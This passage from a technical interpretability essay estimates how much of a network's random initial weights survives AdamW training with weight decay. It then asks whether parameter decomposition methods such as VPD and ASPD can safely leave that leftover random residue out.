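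Training can also produce random-looking weights. In *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026), a small trained network developed connections much like the sparse random ones Hänni and colleagues designed by hand. Discarding weights because they look random could therefore remove something the network learned.

### How much of the initial draw survives

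The inference would hardly matter if training erased the residue. The fraction $\rho$ that survives depends on the weight decay $\lambda$ and on the learning rate $\eta_t$ at each step. For AdamW, the usual optimizer for large language models, Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Straight to Zero*, give it as

$$\rho=\prod_{t=1}^{T}(1-\eta_t\lambda)\;\approx\;e^{-\lambda\bar\eta\,T},$$

where $\bar\eta$ is the average learning rate. A typical weight decay is 0.1. At a constant learning rate of 0.0003, 100,000 steps then leave $e^{-3}$, or about 5%. Most training runs lower the learning rate as they go, which preserves more:

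| Learning rate, starting at 0.0003 | Left after 100,000 steps | Left after 1,000,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| constant | 5% | $9\times10^{-14}$ |
| falls linearly to one tenth | 19% | $7\times10^{-8}$ |
| falls linearly to zero | 22% | $3\times10^{-7}$ |

The table ignores the brief warm-up at the start of training. After a million steps, the leftover random weights are too small to matter except in contrived cases.

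Model width also affects these figures. Under a widely used scaling rule, a model 16 times as wide gets one sixteenth of the learning rate, so the constant schedule would leave 83% after 100,000 steps instead of 5%. *How to set AdamW's weight decay as you scale model and dataset size* (2024) treats the trained weights as a moving average of past updates, in which older updates count exponentially less. Bergsma and colleagues explain that, on this view, a wider model should get proportionally stronger weight decay, which would bring the figure back to 5%.

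The effect of small leftover random weights depends on what else the unit contains. If training has only shrunk the unit's random weights, for example to a twentieth of their original size, this only scales the unit's output, and a readout can compensate by multiplying by 20. The unit is then still an ordinary random feature, so the theorems apply to it directly.

In most trained units, however, the learned part $L(x)$ is much larger than the residue's contribution $\zeta(x)=\rho\,w_0\cdot x$. Whenever $|\zeta|<|L|$,

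$$\max(0,L+\zeta)=\max(0,L)+\mathbb 1[L>0]\,\zeta.$$

The leftover random weights then add a random *linear* function, which the learned part switches on and off. They add no nonlinearity, apart from slightly moving the point where the unit turns on. The lower bounds for random ReLUs don't apply to this term, because its switching is learned.

If the readout weights are unrelated to the initial weights, these small terms mostly average out. If each term has a standard deviation of 0.05, half of the units are on and the squares of the readout weights add up to one, the terms change the output by about 0.035. For an output with a variance of one, this accounts for roughly 0.1% of the variance, so ignoring the residue would usually be harmless. But a readout can also line up with the initial weights, as in Barzilai's proof, where a far smaller residue has a decisive effect.

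Direct measurements are scarce. In *Sign Lock-In*, usually well under half of the weights changed sign. In tests on models from about 30 million to over 10 billion parameters, weights in larger models came close to zero less often, which makes sign changes rarer.

This persistence is hard to explain by a 5% residue alone. If the learned changes were typically as large as the initial weights and unrelated to them, a 5% residue would preserve only about 51.6% of the signs. Either the initial weights shrank much less in those models, or the learned changes tended to keep the initial signs.

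The same paper also reports on networks trained from a structured sign pattern instead of a random one. Measures to preserve that pattern reduced the rate of sign changes to about one in a thousand and raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by about one point. So networks can adapt to quite different sets of signs. This doesn't show whether a network that has adapted to one set could work without it, and the paper explicitly leaves open what the signs contribute to the computation.

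Initial randomness can also affect the learned weights through the updates, since early updates depend on the initial weights and later updates depend on the early ones. Even if $\rho$ shrinks to zero, the learned weights may therefore look quite different from those of a network with another initial draw.

### What parameter decomposition can leave out

Parameter decomposition is an attempt to split a network's weights into mechanisms, only a few of which matter on any given input. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) describes two early versions. Attribution-based parameter decomposition trains a set of components to add up to the original weights and keeps only the most important ones active on each example. Stochastic parameter decomposition uses simpler components, rank-one matrices, and trains a second model to predict which of them matter on each input.

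VPD, the newer method of Bushnaq and colleagues, puts whatever the pieces miss into a removable remainder, as described earlier. It thus tests whether leftover weights matter and needs no theorem to say that they don't. The results are mixed. Bushnaq and colleagues split the 24 matrices of a small language model into 38,912 pieces, of which about 10,000 ever matter. Removing only the remainder raises the loss from 2.71 to 2.72. The original model had a loss of 2.72 after about 82% of its training, so the remainder does contribute something, but not much. (The remainder contains whatever the pieces fail to reproduce, learned or not, so this isn't a measurement of the residue.)

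Keeping only the pieces that VPD identifies as important on each input raises the loss to 2.94, a level the original model reached after 12% of its training. In the second layer, 848 pieces are important on at least one input, while the layer's six matrices have a combined rank of up to 4,608. A random residue would have full rank, so these 848 pieces couldn't contain all of it. The rest would lie in the remainder or in pieces that are never important. The higher loss could come from discarding useful residue, but an imperfect decomposition of the learned weights could explain it equally well.

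VPD also tests combinations of partial removals that an adversary chooses to do the most damage. The divergence from the original output is 0.83 after 20 search steps and 25 after 160. Weights that seem unimportant when removed together can therefore matter when removed selectively. Bushnaq and colleagues doubt that a good decomposition should withstand every such attack.

It may still be possible to decompose residue that the model uses. In the example with 10,000 sparse bits, the random matrix is a sum of 10,000 rank-one pieces, each of which reads one bit and writes that bit's random weights to the hidden units. Only three pieces are active on any input, so the description is sparse even though the weights are random. But it has to include the exact weights drawn at initialization, because the readouts depend on them. If the inputs are dense, nearly every piece may be active all the time,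 and a penalty on active pieces then favors putting useful residue into the remainder.

A decomposition can also go wrong if it treats each matrix separately. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) argue that a weight matrix has many possible decompositions and that the weights alone don't show which parts the model uses. Their method, ASPD, therefore ties each part to a feature of the model's activations and trains the parts to reproduce the matrix's own output. It omits VPD's training terms for matching the weights and for robustness to ablations.

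ASPD works better on larger models. In one test, a language model had to pick which of five text examples didn't belong to the same piece as the others. On a matrix from Gemma-2-2B, it was right 62% of the time for ASPD's pieces and 20% of the time for VPD's, which is no better than guessing. But ASPD could ignore a residue that accounts for 0.1% of a matrix's output with almost no penalty, even if later layers depended on it. VPD could in principle detect that dependence, because it is trained on the final output.

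A researcher with a copy of the initial weights could test the residue by deleting it and, separately, by replacing it with a new random draw of the same size. In the earlier erf example, where the leftover weights smooth the activation function, deleting them would turn $\mathrm{erf}(z)$ into $\mathrm{erf}(\sqrt3\,z)$, while a new draw would leave the output nearly unchanged. A decomposition could then treat the residue as noise with a known variance, but couldn't omit it. In the random AND layer, a new draw would ruin the readouts, because they depend on the signs of the original weights. The residue would be safe to discard only if deleting it had no effect on either typical inputs or the rare ones where a sparse combination of features occurs.
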